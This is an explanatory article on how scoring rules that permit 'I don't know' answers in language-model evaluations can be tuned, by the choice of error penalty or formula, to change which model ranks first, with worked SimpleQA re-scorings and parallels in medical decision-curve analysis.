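# How Scoring Rules for Abstention Can Be Tuned to Favour Their Authors

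## What an abstention score is and which choices its author makes

An abstention score is a way of grading a test that accepts "I don't know" as a reply. Researchers use such scores on the AI language models behind chatbots because these models often state false things confidently, and a model that says "I don't know" when it doesn't may serve its users better than one that always answers. The grader has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, which a plain count of right answers leaves out. Reasonable people disagree about this, and the choice can determine which model ranks first.

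Suppose two systems take a test of 100 questions. System A guesses often and gets 60 right and 35 wrong, abstaining on 5. System B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, abstaining on 40. If the test's author counts only right answers, A wins 60 to 50. If the author subtracts wrong answers from right ones, B wins 40 to 25. Both rules are ordinary, and the systems gave the same replies under each.

Plain accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, never rewards "I don't know". An abstention earns the same zero as an error, so even a wild guess can only help the score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the models' confident errors to this incentive. Most current tests work this way, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and two well-known multiple-choice exams for models,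 MMLU-Pro and GPQA, have no "I don't know" option at all. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a real pair much like A and B. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy ranks the company's older model, o4-mini, above the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The older model got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer one got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%.

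### The penalty score

Every reply is correct, wrong or an abstention. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. Accuracy is correct answers as a share of all questions, so abstentions count as failures; accuracy when answering is correct answers as a share of the questions answered. The two invented systems compare like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 50 |
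| Wrong | 35 | 10 |
| Abstained | 5 | 40 |
| Coverage | 95% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy when answering | 63% | 83% |

The penalty score is the correct share minus L times the wrong share. L, the error penalty, is the number of points a system loses for a wrong answer when a right one earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. The score is plain accuracy when L = 0 and becomes the net score, which put B ahead, when L = 1.

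Each L implies a level of confidence above which answering pays. Suppose a system has probability p of being right:

- Answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, and abstaining earns 0.
- Answering therefore pays when p is greater than t = L/(1 + L).

This t is the answer threshold. Kalai and colleagues use four pairs of values in their own experiments:

| Error penalty L | Answer threshold t |
|---|---|
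| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 |

"You lose three points for an error" and "answer only if you are more than 75% sure" amount to the same instruction, at least for a system that accurately estimates its chance of being right and maximizes its expected score.

Some authors give partial credit for abstentions instead of penalizing errors, which is the same rule on a different scale. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention t and an error 0, then subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t), which is −L, for an error. In the example, with t = 0.5, A scores 62.5 points and B scores 70, which rescale to 25 and 40, the net scores from before. The ranking stays the same because every system's total goes through the same subtraction and division.

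Mixed schemes, which both reward abstention and penalise errors, reduce to the same form. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on getting models to abstain when unsure, tells the model that it will get 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. Answering then gives the higher expected score only when the probability of being correct is above 0.7, so the scheme is equivalent to a penalty score with L of about 2.3. Few readers would work out that value from the prompt. Readers would more likely notice the −1 and mistake the scheme for a net score, which has a threshold of 0.5.

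### Chow's rule

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, then at IBM, set it out in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition (reprinted in Ashok Agrawala's 1977 collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns*) and credited it to his own 1957 paper on character recognition. A machine reading printed characters could "reject" an uncertain one and pass it on for a rescan or for a person to inspect. Chow showed that the best policy is to reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading falls below a fixed level, in the sense that no other policy with the same error rate rejects fewer characters.

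Chow's fixed level comes from the costs of a rejection, an error and a correct reading. Chow defined t as (rejection cost − correct-reading cost) / (error cost − correct-reading cost), and the machine should accept a reading only when its probability is at least 1 − t. The answer threshold used here is therefore 1 − t, which can confuse readers of the older literature. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with a rejection cost of 0.2, where the machine answers only when the probability is above 0.8 and treats 0.88 and 0.96 the same. This threshold corresponds to L = 4 in the penalty score.

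For Chow, a complete description of a machine was the whole curve of its errors against its rejections, at every threshold. An abstention score reduces one point on such a curve to a single number, so its author has to choose how much a rejection counts relative to an error.

Because a cost is hard to set when errors and rejections are not measured in the same units, later researchers looked for ways to avoid naming one. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compare Chow's model with two alternatives. One maximises coverage while capping the error rate among answered cases, and the other minimises that error rate while keeping coverage above a floor. They prove that all three models lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer when the expected error is below some threshold. Each model still requires its author to choose one number,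 either a cost, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage.

### What the author decides

The penalty is only the most visible choice. Anyone who writes an abstention test also settles the following, often without much discussion:

1. The size of the penalty runs from 1 in the net score to 4 in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before replying, and to 100 in one condition of *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a paper on training models to hesitate, which takes the threshold from 50% to 80% to 99%.
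2. The formula may be a penalty score, accuracy when answering, an error rate at some fixed coverage, or a blend of several such measures.
3. The denominator may be all questions or only the answered ones, a switch that lifts B from 50% to 83% and A only from 60% to 63%.
4. Someone or something must decide what counts as an abstention, and in Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a test that includes questions a model ought to decline, the default judge is another language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.
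5. The author may tell the systems the rule, as *Honesty over Accuracy* does in its prompts, or apply it afterwards to replies that the systems gave without knowing it, as *Why RAGs Hallucinate* does.
6. The author decides which systems may abstain, and could offer the option to a new method while its rivals have to answer everything.
7. Confidence may take the form of a bare choice between answering and abstaining, or of a stated probability, which *I-CALM* requests to four decimal places and which calls for a different family of scores, the proper scoring rules.
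8. The share of unanswerable questions matters because, under any penalty above zero, each one costs a system that guesses and costs nothing to a system that abstains.
9. The author makes each of these choices at some moment, either before seeing how the systems did or after.

If each of the first eight choices had just two defensible settings, the author could pick from 256 versions of the test. Many of those would rank the systems identically, and some combinations make little sense, so 256 is a loose upper bound on the author's freedom. Still, fixing L alone would not remove that freedom, because the other choices would remain open.

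How a grader classifies hedged answers can be enough to change the winner. Under the net score, B led by 40 to 25. Suppose that A had hedged on 24 of its answers, with something like "possibly 1912, but I'm not certain", and that 4 of those were right and 20 wrong, while B never hedged. If the grader counts hedged answers as abstentions, A's record becomes 56 right, 15 wrong and 29 abstained. Its net score rises to 41, so A wins by a point with the penalty still at 1.

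### Choosing after seeing the results

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called this kind of freedom "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning the many decisions in collecting and analysing data where several options are defensible and the choice can change the finding. For example, in roughly 30 articles from one journal, they found that some authors discarded reaction times below 100 milliseconds as too fast, others discarded those below 150, 200 or 300, and others discarded the fastest 2.5%. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so an author can justify whichever one helps.

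"False-Positive Psychology" reports simulations of experiments in which there was no effect to find, so a conventional test should give a false positive 5% of the time. Letting the researcher pick between two outcome measures, or average them, raised the rate to 9.5%. The rate reached 61% when the researcher could also collect extra participants if the first result was not significant, adjust for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions. The paper also used such freedoms on real data from 20 students, and reported that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people nearly a year and a half younger.

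The 61% figure describes significance tests on small samples with no real effect. It does not apply to abstention tests, because two AI systems usually do differ and the dispute is over which difference should count. In both cases, though, small choices add up when the person making them can see the outcome.

Simmons and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity about the right decision combined with the wish for a particular result, rather than to malice. They cited a large literature on how well people reason their way to conclusions they already like. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) worried that talk of "fishing" or "p-hacking" suggests a researcher who runs test after test and keeps the best one, so a researcher who knows he did nothing of the sort concludes that he is safe. But he may have run a single sensible analysis and still have chosen it in light of the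 data. Had the data been different, he would have chosen another analysis that seemed just as sensible. All the analyses he would have run on different data undermine his statistics, including those he never thought about.

The hedged answers fit this description. Suppose A's developer sees B ahead by 40 to 25, reads A's errors to find out why, and notices that many contain the phrase "I'm not certain". The developer reclassifies them as abstentions, and a neutral referee might agree. But if A had been leading, the developer would have had no reason to read those answers, and the hedged ones would still have counted as errors. The developer made only one correction and believed in it, but it introduced bias because only a losing score would have prompted it.

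Gelman and Loken also say the problem is small when real differences are large, samples are large and measurement is good. Something similar should hold for rankings. If one system is far better than another, the choice of how to score hedges will not change which ranks higher. The author's freedom matters most when the systems are close, or when they differ mainly in how readily they abstain.

### Intent and effect

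A published table with L = 4 and the author's system in first place could have come about in three different ways, and readers cannot tell which from the table alone.

The author may have tuned the rule on purpose, computing the ranking under many penalties and publishing the one that favoured their own system. Gelman and Loken saw no reason to think that researchers regularly do this, but they were giving their impression of psychologists in 2013 and offered no count.

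Or the rule may have changed gradually. The author had a rough idea of the score, looked at early results, and then adjusted definitions and penalties one at a time, each for a defensible reason. Although no one lied, the results still influenced the final rule, and a reader who assumes it was chosen independently of them will trust it too much.

The remaining possibility is that authors honestly disagree about how harmful errors are. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, and they call the value of a response "context specific and subjective". They note that OpenAI's guidance for its models only ranks the outcomes: a correct answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. Under a penalty score, that ranking requires only that the penalty L be greater than zero, so L = 0.1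 and L = 100 both comply. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* justifies its penalty of 4 on the grounds that an assistant that answers from a company's documents should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. A far lower threshold could be reasonable for a brainstorming tool, and a far higher one for checking drug doses.

A developer can choose the penalty for wrong answers honestly and still favour their own system. A developer who thinks errors do serious harm will tend to build a cautious system and write a test that penalises errors heavily, so the system does well on the test. Fixing the penalty before any system has run would prevent the developer from adjusting it in response to results, but the advantage would remain because it comes from what the developer believed at the start.

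## How the size of the penalty decides who wins

Suppose the grader has sorted every reply and the author has settled on a penalty score. The only number left to choose is L, the penalty for a wrong answer. The score is C − L × W, where C is the share of correct answers and W the share of wrong ones. Plotted against L, the score is a straight line that starts at C when L = 0 and has slope −W, so a bold system starts higher and drops faster than a cautious one.

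System A from the earlier example scores 60 points when L is 0 and loses 35 for each unit of L. System B starts at 50 and loses 10. A system that declines every question scores 0 whatever L is. A falls below this always-abstain baseline when L exceeds 60/35, or about 1.7, and B does when L exceeds 5.

The lines are straight because the replies stay the same whatever the penalty. This is true under a closed rubric, where the question does not state the scoring rule. *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the code behind the study by Kalai and colleagues, explains that closed-rubric answers need to be collected only once, and the code then re-scores them at each penalty. A model that knows the penalty may abstain more as the penalty rises, which would bend its line.

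### Where two lines cross

The lead of system 1 over system 2 at penalty L is (C1 − C2) − L(W1 − W2). Setting the lead to zero gives the crossing penalty:

L* = (C1 − C2) / (W1 − W2)

For A and B that is 10/25, or 0.4. A wins at any penalty below 0.4 and B wins at any penalty above it.

A crossing doesn't always exist. System 1 dominates system 2 if it has at least as many correct answers and no more wrong ones. C1 − C2 is then at least zero and W1 − W2 is at most zero, so the lead can't be negative for any penalty L of zero or more.

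If neither system dominates, their correct shares must differ, because with equal correct shares the system with fewer errors would dominate. The system with more correct answers, which we call system 1, must also have more wrong ones, or it would dominate. Its lead is positive at L = 0 and shrinks at a constant rate as L increases, reaching zero at L* and turning negative above it. So each system ranks first under some penalties, and the order changes exactly once.

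A answers 35 more questions than B, and gets 10 more right and 25 more wrong. On balance, its extra answers are right 10 times in 35, or 29% of the time. The scores cross at L = 0.4 because the answer threshold there, 0.4/1.4, is also 29%. The system that answers more questions wins when its extra answers are right more often than the threshold.

*Answer or Abstain* (2026), a theory paper on how many training examples such thresholds require, instead subtracts from a perfect score 1 point for each abstention and K points for each error, where K equals 1/(1 − t), or 1 + L. At a threshold of 0.75, an error counts as much as 4 abstentions, and at 0.9 as much as 10.

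Sometimes two models' scores are equal at such a low penalty that the choice of penalty hardly matters. When Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Their scores are equal at L = 4.6/56, or about 0.08. With the shares that OpenAI had published earlier for nearly the same pair, they are equal near 0.04. Either way, GPT-5-mini leads if an error loses even a tenth of a point, and o4-mini leads only if the author thinks that a model should answer when it is 8% sure or less.

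### More than two systems

With many systems on the chart, the winner at each penalty is the system whose line is highest there. These highest stretches form the upper edge of the set of lines, and a system whose line never reaches that edge never comes first. This can happen even to a system that no other single system dominates.

A system D with 54 right answers and 24 wrong ones would never come first in the example, although neither A nor B dominates it. A beats it at every penalty L below 0.55, and B beats it at every L above 0.29. If D had abstained on 6 of its errors, leaving 18 wrong, it would come first for L between 0.35 and 0.5.

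Changing L alone gives an author a limited choice of rankings. The scores of any two systems cross at most once as L changes, so ten systems have at most 45 crossings and at most 46 different orders, out of more than three million conceivable ones. Averaging the score over several penalties adds no new orders while the replies stay fixed, because the average equals the penalty score at the average L.

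*Honesty over Accuracy* measured such lines by training copies of one small model on logic puzzles, each with a different penalty for errors, and scoring every copy at every penalty. No copy scored highest at all of them. The copy trained with no penalty scored 0.837 when errors went unpenalised but −2.36 at L = 20, where the copy trained at a penalty of 10 scored 0.559.

The authors also trained a larger model on hard competition mathematics, and three of its copies show how wide one system's stretch of the edge can be:

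| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% |

The copy trained at 1 scores higher than the first copy once L exceeds about 0.2, and higher than the last until L reaches about 7. It gets one percentage point fewer answers right than the first copy but makes nearly 50% fewer errors, which improves its score under almost any penalty an author might pick.

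### Four models re-scored

Kalai and colleagues also tested four larger models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They published each model's closed-rubric score at L = 0 and at L = 1, and two points are enough to fix a line. The score at L = 0 is the correct share, and the drop from there to L = 1 is the wrong share. The rest of the table follows, in points per 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | L = 0.5 | L = 0.75 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
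|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 57 | 50 | 43 | −13 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 27 | 16 | 5 | −83 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 25.5 | 13.8 | 2 | −92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 22 | 14.5 | 7 | −53 |

Gemini has the most correct answers and the fewest wrong ones, so it comes first at every penalty. The order of the other three models depends on the penalty, L. Opus answers far fewer questions than GPT-5 or Grok. As L rises, Opus passes Grok at L = 12/17, or about 0.71, and GPT-5 at L = 12/14, or about 0.86. Opus is therefore last at L = 0.5, third at 0.75, and second at 1.

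The penalty also decides whether any of these models is worth consulting. GPT-5, Grok and Opus fall below the always-abstain baseline at penalties between about 1.0 and 1.2, and Gemini follows at about 2.5. An author who wants to show that models do worse than silence can set L = 3, and one who wants to show that they are useful can set L = 1. (Kalai and colleagues found negative scores for all four at L = 3 and L = 9 even when they told the models the penalty.)

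These figures are rough because the published scores have two decimals, so each could be off by half a point on the scale used here. The crossing between Opus and Grok could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.76, and the one between Opus and GPT-5 anywhere from 0.79 to 0.93. Both ranges lie between 0.5 and 1, so rounding can't account for the change of order. But because of rounding, we can't tell who leads at L = 0, where GPT-5 and Grok both show 49. Gemini's dominance over Opus depends on 28 wrong against 30, which rounding could at most turn into a tie.

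Chance is the bigger worry, because a different set of 4,326 questions would have given somewhat different shares. For one system, the variance of the score on a single question is C + L²W − (C − LW)², with C and W as fractions. At L = 1, the gap between Opus and GPT-5 is 2 points, and its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is about 1.9 points if the models' answers are treated as independent. For L between roughly 0.6 and 1.15, the two models are within two standard errors of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance.

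That band is probably somewhat too wide, because all the models were given the same questions and each score averages two answers per question. But every crossing has a band like this around it, because the gap between the scores falls to zero there while the chance variation does not. More questions narrow the band but don't remove it. On a test of 100 questions, B's 15-point lead over A under the net score has a standard error of about 11.5 points.

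Kalai and colleagues warn that their comparison is "not a controlled evaluation across models". They left every model on its default settings and did not try to equalise costs. *Reproducing the experiments* lists total costs of $154 for Opus and $950 for Grok, and it names GPT-5.2 where the article has GPT-5. The re-scoring shows how a penalty reorders real results, but it is poor evidence about which of the four models is best.

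### Picking a side of the crossing

An author who has the counts can quickly work out every penalty at which two models swap places. Someone who wanted Opus to look good would choose L = 1 and call the result the net score, while someone who preferred GPT-5 or Grok would choose L = 0.5 and explain that an error loses half as many points as a correct answer gains. Both penalties are round numbers with reasonable-sounding explanations.

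Round numbers are easy to find because the penalty can be stated either as L or as a threshold. L = 1/3 is an awkward fraction, but it corresponds to a threshold of 25%. Even the narrow range of L from 0.71 to 0.86, where Opus ranks between GPT-5 and Grok, contains L = 0.75, L = 0.8 and a threshold of 45%.

A round penalty is not evidence of whether an author tuned it, because tuners and honest authors are both likely to choose round numbers. Nobody knows to two decimals how much harm an error does. An odd value such as L = 0.83 would look suspicious, but it might come from someone who had measured that harm.

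The distance to the nearest crossing, the penalty at which two models swap ranks, is more informative. GPT-5-mini ranks above o4-mini at every penalty above 0.08, so an author who reports that order at L = 1 had no need to tune the penalty. An author who ranks Opus above GPT-5 at L = 1 might have had a reason to tune it, and readers can check this only if the author publishes the counts.

The size of the penalty also determines whether a new method counts as an improvement. Kalai and colleagues tried a check in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under the closed rubric, the check lowered the shares of both correct and wrong answers for all four models. It lowers every model's score at L = 0 and raises it at L = 1. The break-even value of L is about 0.2 for GPT-5, 0.3 for Opus, 0.4 for Grok and 0.5 for Gemini.

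The check also nearly removes the author's freedom to reorder the models:

| Model with the check | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 | 20 |

Each model now dominates the ones below it, at least on the rounded figures. Opus rose in the earlier table because it abstained on about a third of the questions. Once the other models also abstain, a high penalty no longer gives Opus an advantage.

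*Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses a model's certainty to decide how long it should reason, and openly reports results in which the winner changes with the penalty, L. In one comparison, the method scored 0.34 points below the baseline with no penalty and 0.11 below at L = 0.25, but 0.12 above at L = 0.5 and 0.59 above at L = 1. The four differences lie on a straight line that crosses zero near L = 0.37. If the paper had reported only L = 0.5 and L = 1, readers would have seen the method win both times.

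### The same weight in medicine

Medical statisticians use the same formula to decide whether a diagnostic test is worth having. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* traces the method to a 2006 paper by Vickers and Elkin. They wanted a measure that reflects clinical value, which the usual accuracy statistics don't directly show. Their measure is the net benefit:

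Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would treat. Sick patients whom the test flags for treatment correspond to correct answers, and healthy patients whom it flags correspond to wrong ones. The weight t/(1 − t) is the odds at the threshold, and it equals L. Treating nobody scores 0, as does always abstaining.

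*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* works through a case in which missing a cancer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The threshold is then 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2, and each unnecessary procedure has a weight of 0.25, so four of them cancel out one cancer found.

The idea is older than 2006. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* derives net benefit from a formula by Peirce, who gave each true positive a profit and each false positive a loss. Dividing the formula by the profit leaves one free number, the ratio of loss to profit. The penalty L is also such a ratio. It depends as much on the value of a correct answer as on the harm of an error, so an author can't justify it by the harm alone.

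A closed-rubric test keeps the counts fixed and changes only the weight. *Decision curve analysis* explains that the threshold in a decision curve both sets the weight and determines which patients count as positive. The counts therefore change along the curve, so the curve can bend, and two curves can cross more than once.

The method has become very popular. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* reports more than 3,400 PubMed results for the term in 2022 alone. Users of the method normally plot net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, so a reader can see whether the same model is better throughout that range.

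### Is the penalty just the cost of an error?

An author accused of tuning has an obvious defence: errors cost something, and L says how much. Sometimes this is a complete answer.

An office whose clerks use a system to look up facts might save 10 minutes with each correct answer, save nothing with each "I don't know", and lose 30 minutes repairing each wrong answer. These times set L at 3. If the office's questions were like SimpleQA's, all four models in the earlier table would waste its time, but a ranking by net score would have led it to use Gemini anyway. It wouldn't matter to the office whether an author had chosen L = 3 to favour some system, because 3 is the right value for its purpose.

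The defence works there because the use is specified, its consequences can be measured, and the questions match the work. SimpleQA isn't tied to a particular use, so nobody can say how much a wrong answer matters without knowing who is asking and why. An author who names a use after seeing the results has as much freedom as one who picks L directly, since choosing "brainstorming" or "checking drug doses" also sets the value of L.

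Even when the intended use is known, it may not determine a single weight. *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening*, a study of screening for eye disease, notes that some doctors might act on a 10% risk of a blinding disease and others only on a 20% risk. The corresponding weights are 0.11 and 0.25. If the ranking of two screening tools reversed between those weights, the doctors would be right to prefer different tools. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* goes further and says that in most applications the profit and the loss are unknown and impossible to measure.

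Some questions are also worse to get wrong than others, so a single L is wrong for most of them. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, tried to rate how bad an error would be on each of 15,000 questions. They showed language models four questions at a time, asked which would be the worst to get wrong and which the least bad, and turned the judgements into a numerical severity rating for each question. On a sample of 1,500, the resulting order had a correlation of 0.71 with one from 25 human annotators. That is decent agreement about which errors are worse, but it doesn't establish how many correct answers make up for one error, so the conversion into points remains a choice.

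Dominance also offers less protection when different errors carry different penalties. A system with more correct answers and fewer errors can still lose if its errors are the heavily penalised ones. Lei and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which answered more readily than Gemini 3.6 Flash, had the advantage in subjects where mistakes carried light penalties and lost more where the penalties were heavy.

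Their scheme also needs a penalty for refusing a question that the model had enough information to answer. Raising this refusal penalty has the same effect as lowering the penalty for errors, so it favours bolder models. Lei and colleagues call it "a hyperparameter selected by the evaluator". They set it at 2, then recomputed the ranking of 20 models at values from 0 to 64. The order barely changed between 0.5 and 4, but it shifted noticeably at 8 and substantially from 16 upwards. A company that pays staff to handle every needless refusal might set the refusal penalty well above 8, and it would need a different ranking.

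## Formulas that hide their threshold

Many abstention scores have no L in their formulas but still imply one. A reader can find it by working out how high p, the probability of being right, must be before one more answer raises the score on average. That level is the answer threshold t, and L = t/(1 − t). The threshold is the same for every system under a penalty score, but under the F-score, c@1 and accuracy when answering, it depends on how well the system did on the rest of the test.

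### The F-score

When Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, they wanted a single number for each model. They combined accuracy and accuracy when answering in a harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the lower of two figures. With C for the correct share, the result simplifies to:

F = 2C / (1 + coverage)

The score F is twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of answers given. Each additional answer adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is correct, 2 to the numerator. An answer with probability p of being correct therefore raises F on average when p is greater than F/2, half the system's own score.

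A system with an F-score of 0.8 should answer when it is more than 40% sure, and one with an F-score of 0.1 should answer when it is more than 5% sure. The weaker the system, the more it gains by guessing. Since F can't exceed 1, the threshold never exceeds 50%. The implied penalty is L = F/(2 − F), and a penalty score with that L ranks any two systems in the same order as the F-score does, whichever system's F is used to calculate L.

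Wei and colleagues disclosed a version of this flaw and thanked Adam Kalai, first author of the later study of accuracy and hallucination, for pointing it out. They wrote that a model should always guess when it is at least 50% sure, and proved in an appendix that this holds regardless of its other results. This is correct but understates the flaw, because most models should guess even when they are far less sure.

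Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest F-score of the eight models tested, 8.2 out of 100. It answered 5.1% of the questions correctly and 19.6% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Guessing would raise its F-score if its chance of being right was above a threshold of 4.1%. If it had guessed on every question it declined and got one in twenty of those right, its errors would have risen to 91% of all questions, but its F-score would have risen to 8.9, above GPT-4o mini's.

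Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this result before SimpleQA existed, in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Their proof was for the F1 score, which applies the same harmonic mean to classifiers, programs that sort items into classes. In ordinary cost-based decisions, they noted, the threshold depends only on the costs of the errors, but under F1 it depends on the whole batch. An item with a 10% chance of belonging to a class should get the label if it is the likeliest item in its batch, but not if the batch contains many items with a 50% chance. They also showed that a classifier with no information about which items belong should label all of them. Similarly, a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones gets its best expected F-score on SimpleQA by answering everything.

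As an alternative, Wei and colleagues suggested the penalty score, which they said avoids the loophole but requires a "somewhat arbitrary" penalty. With their example penalty of 9, none of their eight models would have scored above zero. Claude 3 Sonnet would have ranked first, despite answering only 5.7% of the questions correctly, because it abstained on 75%. GPT-4o, which answered 38.2% correctly, would have finished far behind. Few people would choose Claude 3 Sonnet over GPT-4o to answer questions, so an explicit penalty can also produce an odd ranking, but readers can see which penalty was used.

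The F-score is the version that caught on. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, ranks models by it. The formula did not affect first place, because Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both figures that go into the mean. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026), a paper on reducing false statements, uses a similar score to guard against models that refuse too much. *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024) defines the F-score once and calls it "accuracy" after that, so a reader who skips the definition would take the results for plain accuracy. The gap can be large, as on the original SimpleQA, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an accuracy of 28.9% and an F-score of 35.0.

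### c@1

Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, started from a complaint about the net score. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the net score is accuracy plus half a point for every unanswered question. Why half, they asked, and why the same for every system? They proposed to credit each abstention at the system's own accuracy instead, and called the measure c@1, for "correctness at one":

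c@1 = C × (1 + abstention share)

One more answer adds p to the correct count, which the formula multiplies by 1 plus the abstention share. It also removes one abstention, which was worth C. On a test of any length, answering therefore raises the score when p is greater than C/(1 + abstention share).

Under c@1, the threshold for a system that answers everything equals its accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the system would gain by withdrawing any answer it is less than 90% sure of, and at 10% accuracy, only those it is less than 10% sure of. As with the F-score, weak systems have more reason to guess, but the c@1 threshold can exceed 50% for strong systems, while the F-score threshold never does.

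Peñas and Rodrigo considered a constant credit unfair because it ignores how well a system does when it answers. Their measure, c@1, replaces that arbitrary constant with a credit that is larger for stronger systems, even though a user who hears "I don't know" from a strong system is no better off than one who hears it from a weak system.

Their evidence doesn't settle the matter either. They used 44 sets of answers to 500 questions from a 2009 contest to show that c@1 separates systems that accuracy can't. One Romanian entry had 237 right and 156 wrong, and another had 236 right and 264 wrong. Accuracy put both at 0.47, while c@1 gave 0.58 and 0.47. But the first entry had more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so any penalty for wrong answers would also have separated them. At 95% confidence, c@1 could tell two systems apart in 58.4% of comparisons, the net score in 59.3% and accuracy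 in 55.0%. These results support counting abstentions, but they don't favour c@1 over the net score.

### Accuracy when answering

Accuracy when answering seems the most natural measure of reliability, but it is also the easiest to raise. Another answer is expected to raise it only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the current accuracy, so the current accuracy is the threshold. Withdrawing every answer below the threshold raises the accuracy and therefore the threshold, so more answers fall below it.

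If a system is 95% sure on 20 questions, 70% sure on 30 and 30% sure on 50, and these estimates are accurate, it gets 55 out of 100 right by answering everything. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises to 80% (40 out of 50) if it drops the hardest 50, and to 95% (19 out of 20) if it keeps only the easiest 20. Peñas and Rodrigo rejected this measure because it would reward a "cheating system" that answers only one question, the one it is sure of.

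*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, reports accuracy on the questions a model answers as a secondary figure and warns that it "incentivizes hedging". On its test of recalled facts, OpenAI's o3 had higher accuracy over all questions than GPT-5, at 57.0%, but GPT-5 was more accurate on the questions it answered, at 64.3% against 58.2%. GPT-5 also had the higher F-score, so the F-score doesn't always favour the model that answers more often.

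Many authors report accuracy when answering alongside coverage, which at least reveals when a system hardly answers, but the two figures rank systems only once someone names a threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a rescaled penalty score equal to coverage × (accuracy when answering − t), where t is the threshold. They trained a component to decide which of a model's answers to release. On the TriviaQA questions, it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% while the error rate among the answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set, NQ-Open, the component beat the simpler filter it replaced but still scored below always abstaining, which readers could not have learned from coverage and accuracy when answering without a threshold.

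### Two models under five formulas

On the SimpleQA counts from Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 (49% right, 44% wrong) scores higher than Claude Opus 4.5 (37% right, 30% wrong) until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 0.86, above which Claude scores higher. The last column gives the confidence above which each model would gain by answering one more question.

| Formula | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Leader | Implied threshold (GPT-5, Opus) |
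|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.37 | GPT-5 | 0%, 0% |
| F-score | 0.51 | 0.44 | GPT-5 | 25%, 22% |
| c@1 | 0.52 | 0.49 | GPT-5 | 46%, 28% |
| Net score | 0.05 | 0.07 | Opus | 50%, 50% |
| Accuracy when answering | 0.53 | 0.55 | Opus | 53%, 55% |

A penalty of 0.86, where the ranking changes, corresponds to a threshold of 46.2%. The formulas that put GPT-5 first all imply lower thresholds for both models (GPT-5's under c@1 is 45.8%), and the formulas that put Opus first imply higher ones. An author who switches from c@1 to accuracy when answering has in effect raised the penalty above 0.86 without mentioning a penalty. Opus's lead in accuracy when answering is about two standard errors, compared with one under the net score.

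The F-score also weights its two components differently for each model. In *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, Hand and Christen rewrote the harmonic mean as an ordinary weighted average whose weights depend on the method under evaluation. On SimpleQA, the weight on accuracy is 1/(1 + coverage), and the rest goes to accuracy when answering, the figure on which Opus leads. That figure gets 48% of the weight in GPT-5's score but only 40% in Opus's. Hand and Christen argue that the user and the problem should determine the weights. They consider a comparison fair only when the methods flag the same number of items, which on SimpleQA would mean equal coverage.

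### Curves and operating points

If a system attaches a confidence to each answer, an author can choose its coverage afterwards by keeping only the answers with the highest confidence. The error rate among the kept answers is the selective risk, and plotting it against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

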